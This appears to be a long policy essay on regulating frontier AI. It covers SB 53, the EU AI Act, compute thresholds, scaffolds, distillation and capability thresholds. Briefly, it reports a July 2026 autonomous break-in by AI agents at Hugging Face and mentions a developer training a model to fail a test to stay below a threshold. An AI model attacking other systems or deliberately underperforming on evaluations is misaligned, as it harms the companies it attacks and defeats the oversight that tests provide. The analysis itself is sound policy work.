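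The stronger argument is that legislators still lack evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a state that regulates too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The companies with the most expertise design and disclose their own precautions, and the government checks what they say. Under this approach, it makes sense to start with the few companies whose models are most advanced. AEI similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

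A narrow law is also easier to pass. CSIS compared state proposals up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Similar laws across states also lower compliance costs, because a company can prepare much the same documents for New York as for California.

The July incident weakens the argument from evidence. A law meant to inform the government about dangerous events did not require anyone to report an autonomous attack on another company, and the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED pointed out that nobody knows how many similar incidents other companies have not disclosed.

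But this is mainly an argument against the narrow definition of an incident. California could keep the label at 10^26 operations and still require frontier developers to report every unauthorised intrusion by their models. A company whose models never broke into anything would have almost nothing extra to do. Lowering the compute threshold would burden companies more, because every newly covered company would have to publish information about its models even if nothing went wrong. It would also not help with an incident like July's if the models involved already exceeded the threshold.

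### Revising the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Its first report to the legislature is due by January 1, 2027. The department invited public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

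In making its recommendations, the department must take five considerations into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must align with a federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes
2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
3. whether people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply to them
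4. how complicated it is to work out whether the law applies
5. whether outsiders can verify the answer

None of the five directly concerns how dangerous a model is. The department must also consider recent evidence and scientific literature, so it can discuss danger, but most of the list is about making the label easy to apply.

The considerations also conflict. Training compute gives early notice but is hard for outsiders to verify, while tests of ability are easy for outsiders to verify but give late notice. Revenue is simple and can often be verified from audited accounts, but it shows only that a company can afford the duties.

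The three definitions that the department must review do not include that of a critical safety incident. If that definition is the main reason California received no report in July, the annual review may not address the problem, and legislators will have to address it separately.

The review is also a poor way to cover the efficient dangerous model. To do so by compute alone, the department would have to recommend a threshold below 5×10^24 operations, less than half the EU's figure for systemic risk. But the law requires the department to make "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and a threshold that low would cover many models far behind it.

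## Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The compute thresholds in California and the EU are useful only to the extent that training compute tracks danger, which researchers dispute.

### Estimating training compute

The usual formula for a language model's training compute is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition used to predict the next token. The other four are used to work backwards through the model and calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction.

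Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixteenth of California's.

Many large models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion at a time, and is trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count toward training compute, so the total is 6 × (3.2×10^10) × (1.55×10^13), or about 3×10^24 FLOP. Someone who applied the formula to all trillion parameters would get 9.3×10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the EU's threshold.

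One can also estimate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its advertised speed for a week, performs 1.9×10^20 operations. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. At 40% of it, 10,000 of these chips would need a little over eight weeks to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

### The case for a first filter

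Heim and Koessler make the best-developed case for compute thresholds. It has four main premises:

1. Compute tracks capability. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors when they predict text, and models that make fewer errors tend to be better at practical tasks, including dangerous ones.
2. Developers know the amount early. A run that occupies thousands of chips needs careful planning, so the developer can estimate its compute before training starts.
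3. Outsiders can check it. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model.
4. A threshold spares small developers. At 2024 rental prices, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments.

They add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model, but one that wants to stay below a test score might train its model to fail that test.

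They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is only indirectly related to harm. Compute correlates imperfectly with prediction errors, prediction errors with abilities, and abilities with harm. They therefore propose a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer above it would have to notify the regulator, test its model and perhaps take a few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. The test results would determine which safeguards the model needed, and the developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. Most AI rules would not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

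### Whether compute tracks capability

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the link between compute and capability. She points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average of the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% within two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner data, distillation and better methods in the later stages of training, most of which add little to a model's compute.

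These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because they rank models by parameters rather than compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, more than training a 176-billion-parameter model on half a trillion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used more compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that improvements made after training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they argue that these improvements also help the largest models, and some help large models more than small ones, so the models' ranking changes less than their scores. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after critics of the thresholds had begun to persuade politicians, similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

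Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular ability. Code generation has improved steadily across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have developed erratically. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP.

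Defenders treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution. If nobody can predict what the next large model will be able to do, regulators have good reason to require tests of it. But this reasoning supports testing the largest models, whatever their size, and a legislature can't use it to decide where to put a fixed threshold.

The link between compute and danger is weakest for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By mid-2024 one such model had used six times that much compute, and Hooker saw no sign that it was clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological tools, which typically use about a hundredth as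 much compute as general-purpose models and depend more on data quality.

Governor Newsom cited a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He asked whether the state should regulate by cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

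Transformer replies that regulators still need a way to choose which models to evaluate. Without a threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly pose no catastrophic risk. Transformer also limits the threshold's purpose to detecting dangerous abilities when they first emerge, which is most likely to happen in the largest models. It does not settle what to do once smaller models acquire the same abilities.

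Using a compute threshold to decide which models to test addresses the objection that large models are often harmless, because testing can clear them. It does little to address Newsom's warning about small models, since a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. Some versions of SB 1047 tried to close this gap by also covering models whose abilities matched those of models above the threshold, but a developer would have had to test its model to find out whether it qualified.

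### Early estimates and outside checks

Developers can estimate the compute for the main training run in advance, but that run now accounts for a smaller share of the total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run because later training usually added only about 1%. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Leading developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The EU and California both now count this compute, so a developer that continues this training for months may cross a threshold that its original plan stayed below.

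Training compute is also harder to count when several organisations contribute to a model. Hooker points out that developers often release partly trained models for others to continue training, and that groups can pool computers with many different owners. Some developers train expert models separately and then combine them, which raises the question of whether to count the compute for all of them. The European Commission has answered some of these questions since she wrote, but other governments do not have to follow its approach.

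Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute matters little, since the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model at a tenth or ten times the threshold. For a model at 90% of the threshold, though, counting or omitting a round of reinforcement learning could determine whether the developer has any duties.

Outsiders can verify compute only if they have access to the right records. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know which operations went into the finished model and which went into abandoned experiments. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to check its figures. According to Transformer, secret training runs are very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance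 of being caught. But a company can report a lower total without hiding a run if it can choose a favourable way of counting.

Compute is still easier to verify than a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise to test models themselves and that no mature industry of outside testers existed. California has since begun to create one through two new laws. According to the Governor, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

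### The burden on small developers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute differs from the measures other laws use to single out large firms. Banks, for example, generally want to grow, even if growth brings closer supervision. Compute is an expense, so AI companies already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. To show how quickly they succeed, he cites an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth as many parameters. That ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and it compares parameters, not compute.

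Heim and Koessler distinguish gradual improvements in efficiency from deliberate evasion. The distinction matters for deciding whether a company acted in bad faith, but a model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous regardless of why its developer trained it efficiently.

Another problem is that a fixed threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper. The computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $35 million about two years later. More companies could then afford to train the same model, which would be no more dangerous than before.

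Transformer argues that start-ups would suffer more without a threshold, because a law requiring dangerous-capability tests for every new model would ruin many of them. This assumes that the alternative is to impose the full set of tests on everyone. A legislature could instead give small developers lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

### The falling cost of a given ability

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so this is evidence that California's threshold misses many models close to the frontier.

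McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the totals include everything that SB 53 requires. Anthropic also sells Claude in several sizes. If the models below the threshold were mainly the smaller ones, the threshold may be working much as the legislature intended, but if they included the strongest, the "frontier model" label would exclude models at the frontier. Either way, the models could be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties, since one that took 9×10^25 FLOP would be at nine times the EU's threshold.

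Even if a compute threshold starts in the right place, it will become less accurate as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after two and a half years.

If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3×10^25 after one year, 1.1×10^25 after two and 3.7×10^24 after three. A model trained with ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could thus have an equally capable successor below the threshold three years later.

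These rates are rough. The research predates the current generation of models and measures general performance, and the rates for hacking or biology might differ. A fall in the compute needed for an ability also does not mean an equal rise in danger. For example, the same hacking skill will do less damage if companies repair their software in the meantime.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold once would cover more of the dangerous models, but only for a while, and it would also cover many harmless ones. A threshold just low enough to cover the efficient dangerous model would also cover the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example, even if that model were harmless, and would still miss the model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time.

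Even the existing thresholds may soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The second range may prove too high if leading developers keep releasing models below 10^26. Nobody knows how many of these models would be dangerous, but a law that used either threshold would impose duties on the developer of every model above it.

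A regulator could instead lower the threshold every year to match improvements in efficiency, so that it always corresponded to the same level of ability. If it started at 10^25 and fell threefold each year, it would reach 1.1×10^24 after two years. But at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for a run of that size would cost less than $800,000, which many start-ups and some university laboratories could afford. Lowering the threshold to track capability would therefore give up its advantage of sparing small developers.

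Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would instead keep the number of covered models small. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year. Regulators could manage that number, but models below the threshold would gain abilities once confined to the largest models, and no one would be required to test for them. Ball doubts that such a threshold would achieve much, since the few companies it would cover were already testing their models extensively.

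Heim and Koessler see good reasons to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and to raise it if evidence shows that the covered models are harmless or that society has learned to defend itself. They recommended that the US government check at least every couple of months whether its threshold needed to change. But frequent changes would weaken another of their premises, because a developer starting a six-month run needs to know which threshold will apply when it finishes.

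Hooker would replace the fixed number with a ranking. Regulators would give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, using an index that combines compute with other measures, such as results from tests for the risks that concern them. A ranking adjusts automatically and gives regulators a predictable amount of work, but it covers the same share of models in a safe year as in a dangerous one. Developers could not be sure where their models ranked until they knew what competitors had released. Regulators would also need test results from every model in the ranking, an expense that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid.

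Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a new method needs only a quarter of the computation to reach the same performance, a model trained that way with 5×10^24 FLOP counts as 2×10^25. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers disagree on which measure of performance to use, and outsiders would need confidential details of the developer's methods to check the result.

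### The large harmless model and the efficient dangerous model

Heim and Koessler's filter handles the large harmless model reasonably well. At the prices they use, the chips for its training run would have cost about $140 million, so its developer can probably afford to test it. Once the tests find nothing, the regulator should relax the duties. This may take time, because showing that a model has an ability is easier than proving that it lacks one.

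The efficient dangerous model would have cost about $3.5 million to train, and it falls below the filter's threshold, so it would not be tested. A compute threshold can still give some indirect protection against it. If the same hacking ability first appeared in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute required fell threefold each year, the requirement would reach 5×10^24 FLOP in about 2.7 years. A regulator that had required tests of the larger model could use that time to warn hospitals and banks, or to write a rule that covered smaller models. The regulator would get no such warning if the ability first appeared in a small specialised model, as Newsom feared.

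## Systems assembled from smaller models, tools and repeated runs

The compute thresholds in the EU and California apply to one model at a time, but companies also sell products that combine several models or run one model many times. Some researchers worry that such a product could be dangerous even if every model in it is harmless. Their reasoning, the composition argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

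1. Regulators decide which duties apply by examining each model separately.
2. A system's abilities depend partly on how its developer combines and runs the models.
3. A system can therefore have a risk property that none of the examined models has.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. They conclude that safety work on individual systems could miss abilities that appear only in groups. But they are writing about large future networks of agents, so the example doesn't show how well their argument describes today's products.

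The first premise is mostly true of the conditions that trigger duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute. The survey leaves out American state laws, but California's SB 53 fits the pattern because it counts only the computation used to train or modify a model. The EU is a partial exception because the Commission can consider a model's tools when deciding whether to designate it.

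The second premise, that a system can do more than the models in it, is hard to dispute, because a model with a web browser can look up facts it never learned. But the conclusion follows only if the gain is large enough to create a danger, and a system can be better than its parts while still being far weaker than the models that worry legislators. The most useful experiments therefore compare smaller models in a scaffold with a larger model.

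### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to run it many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, 92% in 50 and 99.4% in 100. A tester who ran it once on each task would report a score of 5%.

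The formula works only if the model has the same chance on every task. Suppose instead that it succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others. Its average is still 5%, but 50 tries at each task would solve only about half of them, and further tries would add almost nothing.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model solves problems from a mathematics test 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts that it will solve 96% of them within ten tries. The prediction falls to 61% when it is calculated from the model's success rate on each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model may not help much either. The success rates of Llama and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models tend to fail on the same problems.

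The system must also recognise a right answer when it produces one. If a checker picks at random among the answers it accepts, Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a right answer is:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here a is the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that a try is accepted at all. With enough tries, the result approaches a / s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

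For the model that succeeds 5% of the time, suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then a is 5% and s is 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.75%. The system submits a right answer at most about 51% of the time, however many tries it gets. If the checker accepts just 1% of wrong answers, the figure is 80% after 50 tries and never rises above 84%.

Majority voting is much worse than a good checker at picking out correct answers. When Llama generated many answers to each mathematics problem, at least one was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Using other language models as judges also has limits, because the judges make the same mistakes as each other. In one set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges.

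Some tasks are easier to check than others. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests, but nobody has an automatic test for good legal advice. Hacking may be closer to proofs and programs, since an intruder can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, although each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice.

### Tools and memory

A scaffold can greatly raise a model's score without further training. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the results table of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

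The two setups differ in what information the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The earlier GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same change, and the total cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

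Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was a plain loop that alternates between thinking and acting. Another gave the model separate roles for planning, acting and rating the result. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs that a software fault interrupted. Part of the gain may come from tools, because the plain loop used a different web browser and had no text editor.

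On the harder questions, scaffolds helped the most capable of the three Anthropic models the most, although Starace had predicted that they would matter less for more capable models. Scaffolds may therefore leave the ranking of models largely unchanged, even if they raise every score.

Scaffolding can also add expense without adding ability. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters completed one software task in every scaffold tested, but the most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares ten setups. By one of its measures, seven of them, including a full scaffold based on the scientific method, did no better than the best of 15 separate one-shot runs.

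### Several agents working together

Adding agents improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent, which fits the example Tomašev and colleagues chose. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

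Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the demands of coordination. Agents in a group must share a fixed budget and summarise what they know in messages, which loses detail. When a single agent already solved more than 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. Groups also multiplied errors, by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

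These experiments compare a group with one agent. They show that weak models can gain from working together, but not that a group of them matches a strong model.

### Small models against larger ones

The closest match comes from software repair. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 programming tasks. The model solved 67.0% of them in one try. When it made eight tries at each task, at least one try succeeded on 79.0% of them. A selector that could not see the hidden tests chose among the eight and reached 76.4%, the same score reported elsewhere for Claude Opus 4.5, at a similar cost of about a dollar a task.

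The two models did not run under the same conditions, and Opus might also have improved with eight tries and a selector. More tries would not have helped nano much, since doubling them to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one right answer only to 79.2%.

A smaller model can match a larger one more easily if a perfect checker selects from its answers. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B with such a checker can equal a version with almost nine times as many parameters on two mathematics tests. Few users have a perfect checker outside formal proofs and similar work.

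Another way to help a small model is to give it less to do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which then took four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The best scaffold raised its average score from 49% to 91%, mostly by moving the reasoning into ordinary code. The stronger models had seen 5% of the questions with their answers and had in effect solved part of the problem in advance. The small model itself was no more capable than before, but a customer who bought the whole product would get the higher performance.

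The ARC-AGI-3 contest is a more dramatic example. Tufa Labs led at the halfway stage in June 2026 with a small open model that played the puzzles by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56%. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at 2.82%. The winning score is also slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup, but the contest may have used different puzzles, and its entrants could design their systems for this one test.

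Other results are weaker. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran small models in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required finished files. A model with 0.75 billion parameters scored 0.664 out of 1 in the best scaffold, which Wang and Huang had written. This was slightly above the 0.632 that a model six times its size scored in a weaker scaffold. But the small model scored only 0.503 and 0.431 when they ran it again, and the larger model scored 0.968 in the best scaffold. Removing a rule that stopped the model from repeating the same action lowered the small model's score by 0.411. A good scaffold may help small models largely by keeping them from getting stuck.

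*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) reports only a small gain from using one 8-billion-parameter model to summarise the history, choose actions and correct code. The model's score on a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps rose from 5.4% to 8.9%. A 33-billion-parameter model had scored 7.1%, and GPT-4o 48.8%. With 168 tasks, the difference between 8.9% and 7.1% is 15 successes against 12, which could easily be chance.

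In Starace's results, whether the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Opus depends on the scaffold each model uses. On the harder questions, with interrupted runs counted as failures, Sonnet scored 62.0% in its best scaffold and Opus scored 55.8% in the plain loop. But Opus scored 69.8% when it used the same scaffold as Sonnet. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did not match Opus in any scaffold.

Smaller models can match larger ones on some tasks that are easy to check, especially when the larger model runs without a similar scaffold. When both use the same scaffold, the larger model usually performs better. This advantage matters for the EU's relative test of high-impact capabilities, although a system can be dangerous without matching the newest models.

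### Distillation

A developer can also strengthen a small model by distillation. The small model (the student) may learn from worked examples that a stronger model (the teacher) has written, or from the teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts.

Unlike a scaffold, distillation changes the model itself. Anyone who tests the student properly can find its new ability, so distillation does not support the composition argument. Distillation is a problem for laws that rely on training compute, because much of the computation behind the student's ability went into training the teacher, and neither the EU nor SB 53 expressly counts that computation.

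Legislators could require developers to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 5×10^24, the student's total would be 1.05×10^26, above both the European and the Californian thresholds. This would make sense for a student that had learned to hack, but a student that had learned only to sort customer emails would also exceed the thresholds, as would every other small model distilled from that teacher. Many developers would also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher took.

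A more proportionate rule would use the combined total only to decide which students need testing. The developer of the email sorter could then run a few tests and have no further duties.

### Who is responsible for the whole

Suppose three firms each train a general-purpose model with 2×10^24 FLOP. A fourth firm, the integrator, buys access to all three and writes a scaffold that joins them, but trains nothing. A hospital then uses the product to manage its computers.

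| | What it knows best | Duties under the EU's AI Act | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model developer | Its own model | Documentation, copyright policy, and information for firms that build on the model | None |
| Integrator | How the models work together | Duties for systems, if the product's use or interface triggers them | None |
| Hospital | What it uses the product for | Duties for deployers, if the use is high-risk | None |

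No party in the table has to find out whether the combined product can do something catastrophic. The integrator is in the best position to find out, but SB 53 would not cover it even if one of the models were a frontier model, because the integrator did not train any of them. Writing a scaffold would not make it a model provider under the EU's one-third rule either, because that rule is based on the computation used to modify a model.

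If one model did exceed the thresholds, its developer would have to assess that model's risks, but the developer might know nothing about the scaffold or the other two models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to inform the firms that build on their work. The rules do much less to ensure that developers get information from those firms, so a developer might first learn of a dangerous combination from the news. Ansari cites a similar criticism by Kontosis, who finds that the Act leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved.

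### Testing models inside scaffolds

One remedy is to test models inside scaffolds instead of alone. This would reveal abilities that a model gains from tools or repeated attempts, but testers would have to choose the right scaffold. In Starace's experiment, a scaffold that had the model write a plan and then carry it out gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best scores at both levels of difficulty. On the easier questions, the same scaffold cut Haiku's score from 46% to 23%. Starace points out that trying even one other scaffold can show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold used.

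A model might also pass its tests with every scaffold available at its release, then gain a dangerous ability from a better scaffold six months later. Regulators could require new tests when scaffolds improve, though developers would then have to keep paying to test models they had already released.

This approach is less practical for combinations, because no model developer could test them all. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each of these could work in many scaffolds.

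### Duties on integrators

An integrator only has to test the combination it sells. It also controls the scaffold, so it can remove a tool or limit the number of attempts if it finds a problem.

Ansari describes a more cautious proposal by Williams and colleagues for firms that modify or scaffold other companies' models. Regulators would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and only later regulate the downstream firms directly. One reason for caution is that many firms build on models, and most of their products are harmless. A start-up that connects two models to make a homework helper should not have to pay for a study of catastrophic risk.

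Legislators could begin by requiring integrators to report any dangerous ability they discover. This would cost almost nothing for firms that find none, but it might discourage integrators from looking. Requiring them to run a short set of tests would avoid the incentive not to look, but would cost more.

### Duties on inference

The case for regulating inference is that it can partly replace training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a model in which halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If that model is right, a law that counts only training compute ignores an equally important factor. But inference can replace training only up to a point. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, improved very little with eight more tries.

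Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem, because it is so much smaller. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4×10^11 FLOP per token. Fifty attempts of a million tokens each would take 7×10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the 6.3×10^24 FLOP needed to train the model on 15 trillion tokens.

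The total would depend much more on the model's popularity. If 100 million people each generated 1,000 tokens a day with the same model, they would use 1.4×10^22 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in about two years, even if they asked only for recipes. A threshold for the computation used on a single task would better measure repeated attempts, but legislators would have to define what counts as a task. This threshold would also cover harmless work, such as a company using a week of computing time to check its accounts.

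Another option, which Ansari attributes to Heim and colleagues, is to require the companies that supply computing power to keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules. This is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers run long jobs, than for inference, which consists of vast numbers of small requests, often sent automatically. Monitoring inference could also expose what people ask, and it would miss models that people run on their own computers.

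### The assembled system

The assembled system was designed to fit the composition argument. A real product is most likely to resemble it if the work divides into separate parts and something can check the results. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that many agents can attack a company together, but those agents ran on some of the strongest models available, so the attack is little evidence of what groups of weak models can do.

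Regulators might try to cover the system by adding up the training compute of its parts, as the EU does when a developer merges the weights of several models. Six models trained with 2×10^24 FLOP each would then exceed the EU's threshold, but so would a translation product that used six such models, one for each language. A system that ran one of the models 50 times would count as only 2×10^24 FLOP, because its developer trained the model once. The sum grows with the number of different models in a product and doesn't measure what the scaffold does with them, which is what the danger depends on.

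A duty on the integrator would fit better, because the dangerous ability first exists when the integrator joins the models, and a test of the finished product before sale could find it. The model developers' reassuring results could not replace that test, because they cover only the individual models. The duty would still depend on the quality of the tests, and it would not cover people who assemble a system for their own use.

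The EU could also extend the Commission's power to designate models so that it covers systems. If an outside researcher found that the assembled system could break into hospitals' computer networks, the Commission could then impose duties on the firm that sells it, without having to argue that one of the system's weak models was responsible.

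## Duties triggered by measured capability

A compute threshold treats two models the same if they took the same number of operations to train, even if one can break into a hospital's computers and the other is good only at translation. A law can distinguish between them by requiring someone to test what each model can do and imposing duties once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold.

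### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines capability thresholds as abilities, fixed in advance, at which a model needs extra safety measures. A risk threshold instead limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A regulator might similarly decide that releasing an AI model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack on hospitals by more than 0.1 percentage points.

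Whether an ability exceeds such a limit depends on the world around the model. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt one such attack a year. A model at ability level A raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.0005 percentage points, and a model at level B raises it by 0.002. Level A then adds about 0.05 points to the yearly chance and level B about 0.2, so only B exceeds the limit. If hospitals repaired their software and prevented three quarters of the extra successes, B would add only 0.05 points and would become acceptable without any change to the model.

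Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they address the harm itself. Risk thresholds also let a regulator compare hacking with biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths. But nobody can estimate the inputs reliably. In the hospital example, a regulator would have to know how many groups would try and how much the model would help each one.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They would keep training compute as a first filter. They criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asking how likely that harm is. A company that ignores likelihood may set its threshold too low and restrict a model that few criminals could use.

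### From a harm to a duty

To write a capability threshold, a legislature or company has to get from a harm to a duty in five steps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, took them as follows for hacking in the version of April 2025:

1. Name a harm. OpenAI wants to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
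2. Name the ability that enables it. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without help.
3. Choose a test, such as a set of practice networks to break into.
4. Set a score. OpenAI published no number. An internal group weighs the results and advises on whether the model has reached the level.
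5. Attach a duty. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a "High" model.

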